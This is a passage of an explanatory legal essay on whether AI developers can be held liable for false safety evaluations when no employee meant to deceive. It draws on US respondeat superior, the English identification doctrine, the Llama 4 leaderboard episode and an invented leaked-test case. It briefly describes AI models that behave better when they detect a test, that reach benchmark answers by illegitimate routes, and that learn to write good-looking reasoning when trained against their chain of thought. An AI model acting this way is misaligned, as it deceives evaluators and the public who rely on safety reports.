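# Holding AI developers responsible for misleading safety evaluations when no employee meant to deceive

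## How a safety claim can be false when nobody lied

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour and publish many of the results, some of which turn out to be wrong. A court or regulator may then have to decide whether the company is to blame. Many laws against deception assign blame only if someone intended to mislead, knew the statement was false, or ignored an obvious risk that it was. Because a company has no mind, courts treat the minds of certain employees as the company's own. Legal systems differ over which employees count and whether a court may add together what several of them knew. The hard cases are those in which a published result is false but no employee both knew that and chose to publish it.

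### What developers test and publish

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The developer uses the result to decide whether to release the model or to inform others about it. The simplest kind is a list of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. For instance, to find out whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, testers write hundreds of requests that it should refuse, run them through the model and calculate the percentage it refuses. Readers want to use that percentage to estimate how the model will respond to future users' requests, but they can do so only if the test requests resemble those requests and the model treats both alike.

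A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.8 begins with evaluations of three dangers: help with chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and "high-stakes misalignment", roughly a model pursuing aims its developer never intended where the damage could be serious. Anthropic concluded from these that Opus 4.8 did not extend capabilities beyond those of the company's strongest model, and conclusions like this matter more to most readers than any single score.

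A developer's safety framework is its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve developers. It recommends that when a measured sign of risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, development or deployment pauses. Under such a rule, a wrong measurement can leave a safeguard switched off. The twelve frameworks fell well short of the recommended form, with a median score of 18% on the paper's 65 criteria and a top score of 34%. Many used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for steps as serious as halting development. Such wording makes legal claims difficult, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to consider something. It is much easier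 to prove that a company reported a false refusal rate.

Many people act on these documents. Stelling and colleagues list regulators, investors, campaigning organisations and businesses that build a developer's model into their own products, and both California and the EU now refer to safety frameworks in their rules for AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds insurers and ordinary users. It says these readers mostly have to take the developer's word because public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. The paper argues for outside audits, and some of its authors have a stake in that remedy because they work at organisations that carry out outside assessments. But their description of the problem is hard to dispute, since a reader who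 sees "97%" in a system card cannot rerun the test.

### How many hands a result passes through

Someone writes the test requests or gets them from an outside group. Another team assembles the training data and is supposed to keep the test requests out of it. Engineers run the test, and a person or a second model grades the answers. An analyst calculates a percentage from the grades, a writer describes it in a sentence, and reviewers approve the sentence, often a few days before a release date that nobody wants to postpone.

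Developers' correction notes show the kinds of errors that can enter a safety report without anyone lying. One day after publishing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company removed a quotation it had attributed to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of findings by an outside evaluator, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the evaluator's report. Two days after the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections because they carried the wrong model's name. These errors were small, and the company published the corrections itself. Errors like these can happen when a document has many contributors and none of them has seen all the underlying data.

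A result can also rest on something less objective than a test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by an independent evaluation group, assessed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. If the claim were wrong, anyone looking for a person who knew it was wrong would have to consider 16 people who had each given an honest opinion.

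Errors also enter during training, long before anyone tests the model. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, lists several. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which safety staff read for signs of trouble. If training rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes it less informative to read. A technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward calculation. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood also lists a miscommunication over the same issue in the earlier Opus 4. Its criticism is of the company's processes and does not depend on anyone having lied.

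Corrections sometimes invite suspicion because they favor the company making them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed several figures for its GPT-6 Astra model after first posting them on 3 September 2026, and that some of the changes improved Astra's numbers while lowering those of models from its rival Anthropic. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 records that Anthropic lowered its own model's score in one configuration of a web-research test, from 74.72% to 74.01%, after better detection of unintended solutions turned up nine more answers that the model had reached by an illegitimate route. Honest errors should lead to corrections in both directions over a long run, but one or two corrections prove very little about anybody's motives.

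### Four questions to keep apart

Arguments about misleading evaluations tend to run together four questions that have separate answers.

1. Was the statement false or misleading? A statement can mislead although every word of it is true, if it leaves out something that changes how a reader would take it.
2. Was it material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of a reasonable reader? A mislabelled chart usually is not. A refusal rate that is far too high may well be.
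3. What mental state does the law in question require? This is a matter of law and has nothing to do with what happened at the company. One sentence in a system card can fall under several laws at once, each with its own requirement.
4. Whose mental state counts as the company's? Lawyers call this step attribution: treating a person's act or mental state as the company's own.

The fourth question arises only because of the third. A false and material statement may be enough for liability under a law that requires no mental state, since the court then has none to attribute to the company. But if the law requires intent, the whole case can depend on which employee's state of mind the court is willing to consider.

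The law ranks mental states by how culpable they are. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that many US states have drawn on, lists four, from highest to lowest: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Other branches of law use similar categories under varying names. Strict liability ranks below all of these because it requires no mental state. Proof of a higher mental state also satisfies a law that requires only a lower one. In the examples below, an employee publishes a refusal rate that is too high.

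| Mental state | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Acting in order to bring about the result | She publishes the figure so that customers will think the model safer than it is. |
| Knowledge | Being aware of the fact, whatever the aim | She knows the figure is wrong and publishes it to meet a deadline. |
| Recklessness | Seeing a serious risk and going ahead without good reason | A colleague has warned her that the test may be faulty, and she publishes without checking. |
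| Negligence | Missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed | It never occurs to her to check the test, though any careful tester would have. |
| None | No fault of any kind | She makes every reasonable check, and the figure is still wrong. |

The most important step down is from recklessness to negligence. In the usual criminal-law sense, a reckless person is aware of the risk, unlike a negligent one, so proving recklessness still requires evidence of what someone knew. Negligence compares conduct with a standard of care, which is much easier to apply to an organisation as a whole.

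### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

A dispute from April 2025 shows how much the four answers can differ. It was about how good a model was rather than how safe, but a safety score could go wrong in the same way.

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a rating for each model on a scale like the one used for chess players. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time.

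On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models for anyone to download, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers reading Meta's documentation then noticed that the high score came from a different version of Maverick than the one people could download. Meta had submitted "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it described in fine print as "optimized for conversationality".

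Within days, LMArena wrote that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the variant's answers in these were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable version to its rankings. Later that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with Meta's chief executive, that this version ranked 35th.

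Meta did not admit to any deception. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one happened to do well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a different charge, that Meta had trained its models on test questions. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* quotes him attributing the uneven quality users were seeing to implementations that still needed fixing. Zuckerberg was more candid about the variant, telling Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning.

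Meta's statement was literally true. The announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an experimental chat version, and an experimental chat version had earned it. But the statement appeared in a bullet point promoting the model that readers could download that day, and at least one expert reader drew the wrong conclusion. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows model releases closely, told The Verge that the ranking had really impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. The case for materiality looks strong, at least for a developer choosing a model by its ranking, because the experimental version ranked second and the downloadable one 35th. Willison called the score "completely worthless" to him because he could not use the model that had earned it.

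There is little evidence of what anyone at Meta knew or intended. The most damaging remark came from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, in an interview with the *Financial Times*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him conceding that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His remark is therefore decent evidence of what people inside Meta believed had happened, but weak evidence of who decided what, or why. Zuckerberg's comment, made in an interview some weeks after the announcement, shows what he knew by then but not what he knew on 5 April. It is unknown whether the person who wrote the bullet point had any idea how the downloadable version would rank, or whether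 anybody at Meta had measured it. A team could have thought in good faith that the word "experimental" was enough disclosure. The Verge noted that LMArena's rules did not explicitly prohibit what Meta did.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) treats the episode as similar to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner during official tests than on the road. It defines a defeat device by three elements: a way of detecting the test, a concealed switch in behaviour, and better performance under test as a result. Maverick clearly fits two of them. The concealment is doubtful, and that could matter a good deal in court. Meta did mention the experimental version, though not prominently, and Ferrara's definition excludes switches that the operator declares.

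A leaderboard score can also come out too high because of selection, which is harder to see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. A rating based on a limited number of votes contains some luck. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best one is therefore partly selecting for luck, and the published rating will on average overstate the winner's quality, even if the company reports it accurately. The size of the effect is disputed. In *Our response*, Arena objected that the paper had illustrated the effect with a simulation that used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena put the real boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to turn an even match into roughly 52 to 48, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Both sides have an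 interest in the dispute. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, or at its research lab, and Arena was defending its own product. On Arena's figures, this luck could not explain a drop from second place to 35th, and the customisation is a far more likely cause.

Arena has since changed its rules. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, requires a developer that wants a leaderboard score at launch for a model not yet generally available to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. The rule is meant to keep Arena's rankings accurate, but it would also change the legal position if the Maverick episode were repeated. Investigators would have a statement that was plainly true or false, and they could ask the representative who made it what they knew.

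### An invented example in four versions

The following example, including its people and numbers, is invented because too much is unknown about real episodes to test a legal rule on them.

An AI developer publishes a system card containing the sentence "The model refuses 97% of harmful biology requests." The figure comes from a test in which the model refused 970 of 1,000 requests. But 900 of the 1,000 had leaked into the training data, along with the correct response, a refusal. The model had in effect memorised these and refused all 900. It refused 70 of the 100 requests it had never seen. Only the unseen requests show how the model will respond to the public, and it carried out 30% of those, not the 3% that a reader of the card would infer. If users sent 10,000 such requests, the reader would expect 300 harmful answers, but the better estimate is 3,000.

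The 70% is uncertain because it comes from a sample of only 100. The usual margin of error is about nine points either way, which gives a range of 61% to 79%, well below 97%.

The card's sentence is false as a claim about the model. It would be literally true, but just as misleading, if it read "The model refused 97% of the harmful biology requests in our test." The error is material by almost any standard. A company choosing a model for a public chatbot would want to know about it, as would an insurer. If a safety framework required a refusal rate of at least, say, 95% for release, the model would have passed on the published figure and failed on the real one.

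A similar leak has happened, with milder consequences. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic admitted that it had "incorrectly reported" training the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, when it had also trained on the public test set. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set, which it had not trained on, and stated that all the reported numbers came from the semi-private set. Anthropic found and corrected the error itself, but did not say in the correction who had known what.

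In the invented case, Ana ran the test, Ben knew of the leak, and Chloe wrote the card. What these three employees know varies between versions, but the published sentence and the model's real refusal rate stay the same.

In Version 1, one employee, Chloe, knows everything. She has read Ben's note on the leak, has Ana's results for each request, and has worked out the 70% herself, but she publishes the 97%. Although her colleagues are honest, she knows the published figure is misleading, and if she publishes it to make customers think the model is safer than it is, she also intends to deceive them.

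In Version 2, each of the three knows only part of the facts. Ana has the results for all 1,000 requests and no reason to suspect a leak. Ben knows which requests leaked, but he hasn't seen the results and doesn't know that anyone is about to publish a figure based on them. Chloe has only the 97% figure from Ana. Anyone who compared Ben's list with Ana's results would find the 70% figure in a few minutes, but nobody does. All three act honestly, though one of them may have been careless, or the company may have been, for having no procedure to bring the list and the results together.

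Version 3 adds a manager. Ben has found some of the test requests in the training data and mentions it, but has not yet counted them. Ana has scheduled a rerun with 1,000 fresh requests, which would show whether the 97% is accurate. The manager thinks a serious leak is likely, sees that a bad result would delay the release, and cancels the rerun. Chloe, who has heard none of this, publishes the 97%. Nobody at the company knows that the figure is false, because the manager cancelled the rerun. The manager has been at least reckless, because they saw the risk and went ahead anyway.

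In Version 4 there is no leak for Ben to know about, and all 1,000 requests are new to the model. It refuses 970 of them, but with ordinary users it refuses 70%, because it behaves better when it picks up signs that it is being tested. Researchers have found evidence of this pattern in real models. Ana ran the test properly and Chloe reported it accurately. Nobody trained the model to behave this way, and nobody has noticed it. Pooling everything the staff know would not reveal the problem, because no employee knows any part of it.

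## Respondeat superior: the company answers for a guilty employee

US courts have long had a rule for Version 1, in which Chloe alone knows that the 97% is misleading. Under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is liable for a wrong that an employee commits on the job. An employee or other agent must commit the whole offence, including its mental state, while acting within the scope of their employment and at least partly to benefit the company. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) explains that in a criminal case, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that at least one employee satisfied every element of the offence.

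The company's liability is in effect a copy of the employee's. If no employee is guilty, there is nothing to copy.

### The sugar rebates

The Supreme Court approved this rule for a federal crime in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909). The Elkins Act of 1903 made it a crime for a railroad to carry goods between states for less than its published rate. The published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the relevant period. The railroad's traffic managers feared that a Detroit dealer, W. H. Edgar & Son, would ship by water instead, so they agreed by letter to an effective rate of 18 cents. The shippers paid the full rate, and the railroad later refunded 5 cents per 100 pounds. A jury convicted both the company and its assistant traffic manager on six counts. The court fined the manager a total of $6,000 and the company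 $108,000.

The railroad argued that its conviction was unconstitutional because the fine would really fall on innocent stockholders, who would lose their property without a hearing. It said that neither the stockholders nor the directors had authorised the rebates, and that they could not lawfully have authorised a crime.

Justice Day, writing for the Court, started from civil law, which already made companies pay for wrongs their agents committed on the job for the company's benefit, even against express orders. He called it "only a step farther" to impose a criminal penalty on the same basis. The railroad had given these managers authority to set rates and had profited from how they used it. Day also argued that laws against rebates had failed while prosecutors could punish only individuals, and that companies now conducted most business. If courts spared companies because of an "old and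 exploded doctrine" that they are incapable of crime, he wrote, the law would lose its only effective means of control. He never quite answered the point about innocent stockholders, beyond observing that the corporation profits from the transaction.

The decision was narrower than the rule that grew out of it. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (Thomas, 2021) points out that Congress had written this form of attribution into the Elkins Act, so the Court was applying a statute. Lower courts then used the same rule under statutes with no such provision, and by 1943 the Supreme Court considered an explicit provision unnecessary. Federal courts now apply the rule to almost any crime.

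### Junior staff, disobedient staff and mixed motives

Federal law sets no minimum rank for the guilty employee. The criminal charge against Boeing over the 737 MAX, for instance, rested on the conduct of two of its technical pilots. According to Thomas, most US states instead follow the Model Penal Code, which generally requires a guilty "high managerial agent".

A company can be liable even for something it told the employee not to do. In the leading case, a group of hotels, restaurants and suppliers in Portland, Oregon, wanted to attract conventions to the city. The group asked suppliers for contributions equal to 1% of their sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from suppliers who did not pay. This was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. One member, Western International Hotels, had a policy of buying only on price, quality and service.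 The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant testified that they had twice told the purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The agent admitted that he had received the instruction and threatened a supplier anyway because he was angry at its representative.

The appeals court upheld the company's conviction. Browning reasoned in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972) that owners press managers for profit, managers press their staff, and employees under that pressure are unlikely to take seriously a general instruction to obey the law if obeying it costs money. The purchasing agent also had complete authority over which suppliers to use. A company in that position could not escape liability by giving orders unless it enforced them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

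Browning relied partly on features of antitrust law. He noted that courts more readily hold a company liable for an agent's acts when the offence requires no specific intent, as is true of most Sherman Act offences. Offences of deception usually do require specific intent, so the case is less direct authority for a false system card than for a boycott, though federal courts apply its general rule to both.

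A company can seldom escape liability on the other two elements. The trial judge in the hotel case told jurors that scope of employment covers an agent's general line of work, including whatever outsiders could reasonably assume the agent had authority to do. Writing a system card is plainly within the scope of Chloe's job. The answer would be less clear for an engineer who boasts about a model's safety from a personal account.

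Courts have weakened the benefit requirement so much that Thomas describes it as a hypothetical inquiry into whether the company could have gained. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis 2016) gives the example of *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California*, in which a lobbyist defrauded the company he worked for to make illegal payments to politicians he was friends with. The court thought the company looked "more like a victim than a perpetrator", but upheld its conviction because the lobbyist could also have had some intention, "however befuddled", of helping his employer.

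### Must anyone identify the guilty employee?

Prosecutors may be able to show that somebody at a company knew the truth without being able to show who. They do not have to put the employee on trial, and in the hotel case Browning held that the acquittal of the hotel's manager made no difference to the company's liability. Courts have not been wholly consistent. Diamantis cites a 1949 decision, *Pevely Dairy Co. v. United States*, that reversed a company's conviction because all the individual defendants had been acquitted.

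The 2002 trial of Arthur Andersen raised the further question of whether jurors must at least agree on which employee was guilty. Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In the autumn of 2001, as an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approached, Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. According to Higginbotham's opinion for the appeals court in *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2004), the waste paper carted from the Houston office usually weighed under 500 pounds but rose to almost 2,500 on 25 October. Prosecutors charged the firm with "corruptly persuading" its own people to withhold or destroy documents. Andersen replied that it was following its ordinary policy on clearing out files.

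Someone had to have done the persuading, and the government argued that five people had, according to PBS's *Arthur Andersen Called to Account*. The best known were David Duncan, who led the Enron audit team and had pleaded guilty to obstruction, and Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer who had reminded colleagues to follow the policy.

After declaring themselves deadlocked, the jurors sent a note asking the judge, Melinda Harmon, whether one juror could believe the culprit was "Agent A", another "Agent B" and another "Agent C" (Hays, 2002, *Jurors in Andersen trial need not agree on who committed crime*). Harmon ruled that they could, as long as each believed that someone at Andersen had "acted knowingly and with corrupt intent". She had found no parallel case, and called her position "terrifying for a district judge".

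The legal difficulty comes from a distinction the U.S. Supreme Court had applied in *Richardson v. United States* (1999). Jurors must agree unanimously on every element of a crime, but they need not always agree on how the defendant committed it. If they all find that a robber used a weapon, for example, they may not have to agree on whether it was a knife or a gun. The employee's identity could be a detail of that kind. But *Alternative Theories of the Crime* (2023) describes the competing theories about Andersen as involving different employees "undertaking entirely separate acts", which makes them look more like separate crimes. Suppose four jurors blame Agent A, four blame Agent B and four blame Agent C. Eight of the twelve are then unconvinced about each agent, so the jury could not convict any of them, but under Harmon's ruling it could convict the firm. The best argument for the ruling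 is that the firm was the defendant, and all twelve jurors would agree that one of its agents had committed the offence, which is what made the firm guilty.

Harmon's ruling still required each juror to find a single agent who had both done the persuading and had the necessary intent. The instruction quoted in *Significant Meaninglessness* described this person as "an agent, such as a partner". Jurors could not establish intent by combining the states of mind of several innocent people.

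The ruling may not have affected the verdict. The jury convicted, and all twelve jurors said afterwards that they had agreed on the same employee, according to PBS NewsHour's *Andersen Convicted of Obstructing Justice* (2002). *Document Destruction After Arthur Andersen* reports that the jurors, in written answers to questions, mainly cited an altered memo that Temple had circulated, not the shredding. In *Verdict A Double-Blow To Andersen*, a commentary written just after the verdict, Cohen observed that the jurors had met the stricter test Andersen had proposed, which made the ruling much harder to attack on appeal. Higginbotham does not list the ruling among the grounds of appeal.

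In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, but on other grounds: the trial judge had misdescribed the elements of the offence. She had told the jury that it could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful", an instruction quoted in the government's brief by Clement, Wray and Collery, *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005), the Court held that the offence requires a persuader who is conscious of wrongdoing, and a link between the persuasion and a particular official proceeding. That December, in *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2005), the Fifth Circuit sent the case back so that the government could move to dismiss the indictment.

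The reversal therefore made the guilty employee's mental state harder to prove under that statute, but it did not change respondeat superior. Harmon's answer to the jurors is still one trial judge's view, and other courts are free to reject it. That answer could matter to an AI developer if, for example, the evidence showed that either Chloe or her editor had read the note on the leak and then put the 97% into the system card, but did not show which of them had done so.

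### Too broad, and also too narrow

Andersen's sentence was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, but the prosecution did more damage. PBS NewsHour reported that the firm had lost hundreds of clients since its indictment three months earlier. "One person did one thing and tore the whole company down," said Wanda McKay, a juror quoted by Diamantis.

Like many critiques of respondeat superior, the Heritage Foundation's *Rethinking Vicarious Criminal Liability* objects that a company is guilty even if its managers have done everything humanly possible to prevent the crime. This describes the federal rule fairly, since a good compliance programme is no defence. An AI developer could require two people to check every published figure for leaks and still be liable for an employee who evaded the check.

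The usual reply is that prosecutors rarely use the rule to its full extent. Justice Department officials said in 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual, and Thomas thinks the rule's excess breadth is now mostly under control. But a charging policy can change with the administration, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who use respondeat superior in civil suits. Prosecutors' discretion also failed to protect Sun-Diamond, and the judges in that case remarked that nothing else keeps deceived companies from being indicted.

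Browning argued instead that the threat of conviction pushes owners and managers to make sure their staff obey the law. An effective compliance programme is still worth having under such a rule, since it leaves the company with fewer crimes to answer for. This is a good argument for making companies try harder, but a much weaker one for condemning a company that had already done all it could.

Thomas considers the opposite fault more serious, which is that respondeat superior misses cases where different people each supply a different part of the wrong. Large organisations divide up their work in this way. The more widely a wrong is spread through a company, the less likely any one person is to be guilty of all of it. Yet Thomas cites research in psychology and philosophy suggesting that people blame the organisation most strongly in these cases. He also thinks the rule helps explain why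 prosecutors charge very small firms disproportionately often.

Companies often pay even when no employee is charged. In 2015 General Motors admitted hiding a fatal defect in its ignition switches and forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree to drop a charge later if the company meets their conditions. Diamantis notes that when critics asked why no individual faced charges, the prosecutor said criminal intent "can be hard to prove". But a settlement doesn't show that the government could have proved its case at trial, and a company confident that nobody knew has less reason to settle.

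Nyquist and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, object in principle to widening the rule. If a court could find a company guilty when no employee was, the company would face an easier standard of proof than a person charged with the same crime. This objection is strong for offences of intent, where the stigma of conviction depends on somebody having meant to do wrong, but much weaker for laws that require only negligence.

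### The rule applied to the four versions

In Version 1, Chloe knows the figure is misleading, publishes it as part of her job and helps the company sell its model. Under federal law, the company would not be protected by her junior rank, her colleagues' honesty or a company policy that told her to disclose leaks. Her motive would not protect it either if she mainly wanted a bonus but also meant to help her employer. The company would have a better defence in a state that requires the involvement of a high managerial agent. If the offence requires intent to deceive, prosecutors must prove that Chloe intended to deceive, not only that she knew the figure was misleading.

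The rule does not cover Version 2 if the offence requires knowledge or intent. Nyquist and colleagues give a nearly identical example. Employee A certifies to a government agency that no conflict of interest exists, while Employee B knows of one but has never heard of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee made it knowingly. Harmon's ruling would not help a prosecutor, since no juror could find that Ana, Ben or Chloe had committed the whole offence. Some courts have tried to solve this problem by adding up what employees know, most famously in *United States v. Bank of New England*. The result could also change under a law that requires only negligence. If a careful writer would have asked whether any test requests had leaked, Chloe was careless in not asking, and the company would be liable.

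The manager in Version 3 suspected a serious leak and cancelled the rerun that would have confirmed it. If the offence requires only recklessness, the manager has the required mental state. If it requires knowledge, the case depends on whether a court treats deliberate avoidance as knowledge. Prosecutors would also have to connect the manager to the published sentence, because Chloe, who suspected nothing, published it. That would be easy if the manager had approved the system card, and harder if the manager had only cancelled the rerun.

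In Version 4, no employee at any rank is guilty, because nobody had reason to suspect that the model behaved differently with ordinary users. The company would therefore not be liable under respondeat superior unless a court were willing to treat the model itself as an agent.

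## The identification doctrine and Britain's senior manager rule

If Chloe had committed fraud in England before December 2023, her employer would almost certainly have escaped conviction. English judges apply a rule much like respondeat superior to civil claims, but not to most crimes that require a mental state. For those crimes, they ask whether the guilty person was senior enough to count in law as the company itself. Lawyers call this the identification doctrine and call the people who qualify the company's "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 shipping case. Parliament has since added two broader ways to convict a company over a fraud, but both still require one person to have committed the whole offence.

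### The washing powder poster

The leading case also involved a misleading public statement that nobody had planned. In September 1969 a Tesco supermarket in Northwich had a poster in its window offering giant packets of Radiant washing powder for two shillings and eleven pence, a shilling below the normal price. One evening a shop assistant, Miss Rogers, found that the cheap packets had run out. She filled the shelf with ordinary ones and did not tell the manager, Mr Clement. Clement, who was supposed to check the special offers, recorded "all special offers O.K." without looking at the shelf. The next day a pensioner had to pay the full price and complained to an inspector. Magistrates fined Tesco £25.

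The offence required no mental state, but Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and Tesco itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The case therefore depended on whether Clement's carelessness was Tesco's own. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that it was not and quashed the conviction. Lord Reid reasoned that a company has neither a mind nor hands, so it must act through people. Someone senior enough acts *as* the company, and "his mind is the mind of the company". This normally means the directors, the managing director and perhaps a few other top officers. Everyone below them, even those with some discretion, carries out orders. A board can put another person in its place, but only by giving that person full discretion to act independently of its instructions.

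Clement had no such discretion. A branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director stood between him and the board. Tesco had also trained him, sent him manuals and inspected his shop every week, and the magistrates considered this a proper system.

According to Hansard (1971), the record of parliamentary debates, an MP complained in May, soon after the decision, that nobody had expected a large firm to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the law. But the complaint has lasted, because the test makes it easier for large companies to escape liability. The owner of a single shop may well put up the poster personally, while the directing minds of a company with hundreds of shops hardly ever deal with a customer.

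### A looser test that criminal courts mostly declined

In 1990 the chief investment officer and a senior portfolio manager of Meridian, a Hong Kong investment company, secretly used funds under their management to buy 49% of a listed New Zealand company, as part of a scheme to get at the New Zealand company's cash. New Zealand law required anyone holding such a large stake to disclose it as soon as they knew of it. Meridian's managing director and board did not know about the purchase, so Meridian argued that the company had not known either.

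The Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, rejected this argument in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Lord Hoffmann's opinion treats attribution as a matter of interpreting each law. If the usual rules would defeat a law's purpose, a court should ask whose knowledge was meant to count under that law. For this disclosure rule, it was the person who had acquired the shares with the company's authority. Otherwise, boards would have benefited from paying no attention to what their investment managers bought.

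Hoffmann's approach would suit AI disclosures because the people who know whether a test was sound are rarely directors. A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018) credits him with displacing the "canonical status" of the old phrase about directing minds. But Lord Justice Davis, reviewing the later cases in the High Court's *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018), found that criminal courts had not followed him very far and still used the Tesco test for offences requiring a mental state, unless the statute pointed to a broader one. In one of those cases, a paper company had entrusted its environmental duties to a manager, and the Court of Appeal still refused to treat his state of mind as the company's.

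### The chief executive who was not Barclays

Davis was deciding whether Barclays could stand trial for fraud. During the 2008 banking crisis the bank urgently needed new investors to avoid a government bailout. Its prospectus that June disclosed a commission of 1.5% for investors from Qatar, who had been holding out for 3.25%. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) alleged that Barclays paid the difference through a £42 million contract for advisory services that were never really expected, and that it hid further payments in a £280 million contract a few months later. The alleged conspirators included the chief executive, John Varley, and the finance director, Christopher Lucas. The individual defendants denied any dishonesty, but for this decision Davis had to assume that the SFO could prove its allegations.

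Even on that assumption, Davis held that the bank was not guilty. The board had reserved the final decision on raising the money to itself and a finance committee, and the SFO's own case was that the executives had deceived both. The executives had considerable freedom to negotiate with the Qataris, but no authority to complete the deal or issue the prospectus by themselves. They needed "entire autonomy" to be the bank's directing mind for that purpose. Varley sat on the committee, but Davis would not treat the committee as knowing what Varley had kept from its other members.

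Davis thought the SFO's argument had odd results. Barclays would have been as guilty as if the entire committee had approved the fraud, and it would still have been guilty of conspiracy if the committee had looked harder at the contracts and stopped the deal. The second result is a good objection to a conspiracy charge, since a conspiracy is complete once people agree to it. It is a much weaker objection to a charge of publishing a false prospectus, because stopping the deal would have prevented that offence.

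He saw "some force" in the criticism that the Tesco test favours large companies. But he pointed out that the board of an international bank cannot follow every transaction, so it would be wrong to assume that companies delegate to avoid blame. That is a fair defence of delegation, but large companies still benefit from the result.

A system card is much like a prospectus in that many people supply its claims and a committee may have to approve it. If the chief executive of the invented AI developer knew that the 97% figure was misleading and hid this from a committee with the final say over publication, the company would probably not be guilty under the identification doctrine, on the reasoning in Barclays.

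### Why English courts do not add minds together

Davis accepted that a committee can be a company's directing mind if its members act together with the necessary knowledge. But prosecutors cannot establish a guilty mind by combining what different people knew or intended. The best-known explanation of this limit comes from a civil claim about a bungalow.

In 1949 a married couple paid £2,400 for a bungalow after an estate agent, Skinner, told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks soon appeared. The bungalow had already subsided four times, and an expert testified that it was not fit to secure a loan. The seller, Strain, knew the facts that made Skinner's statement untrue, but he had not authorised the statement and did not know Skinner was making it. Skinner did not know those facts.

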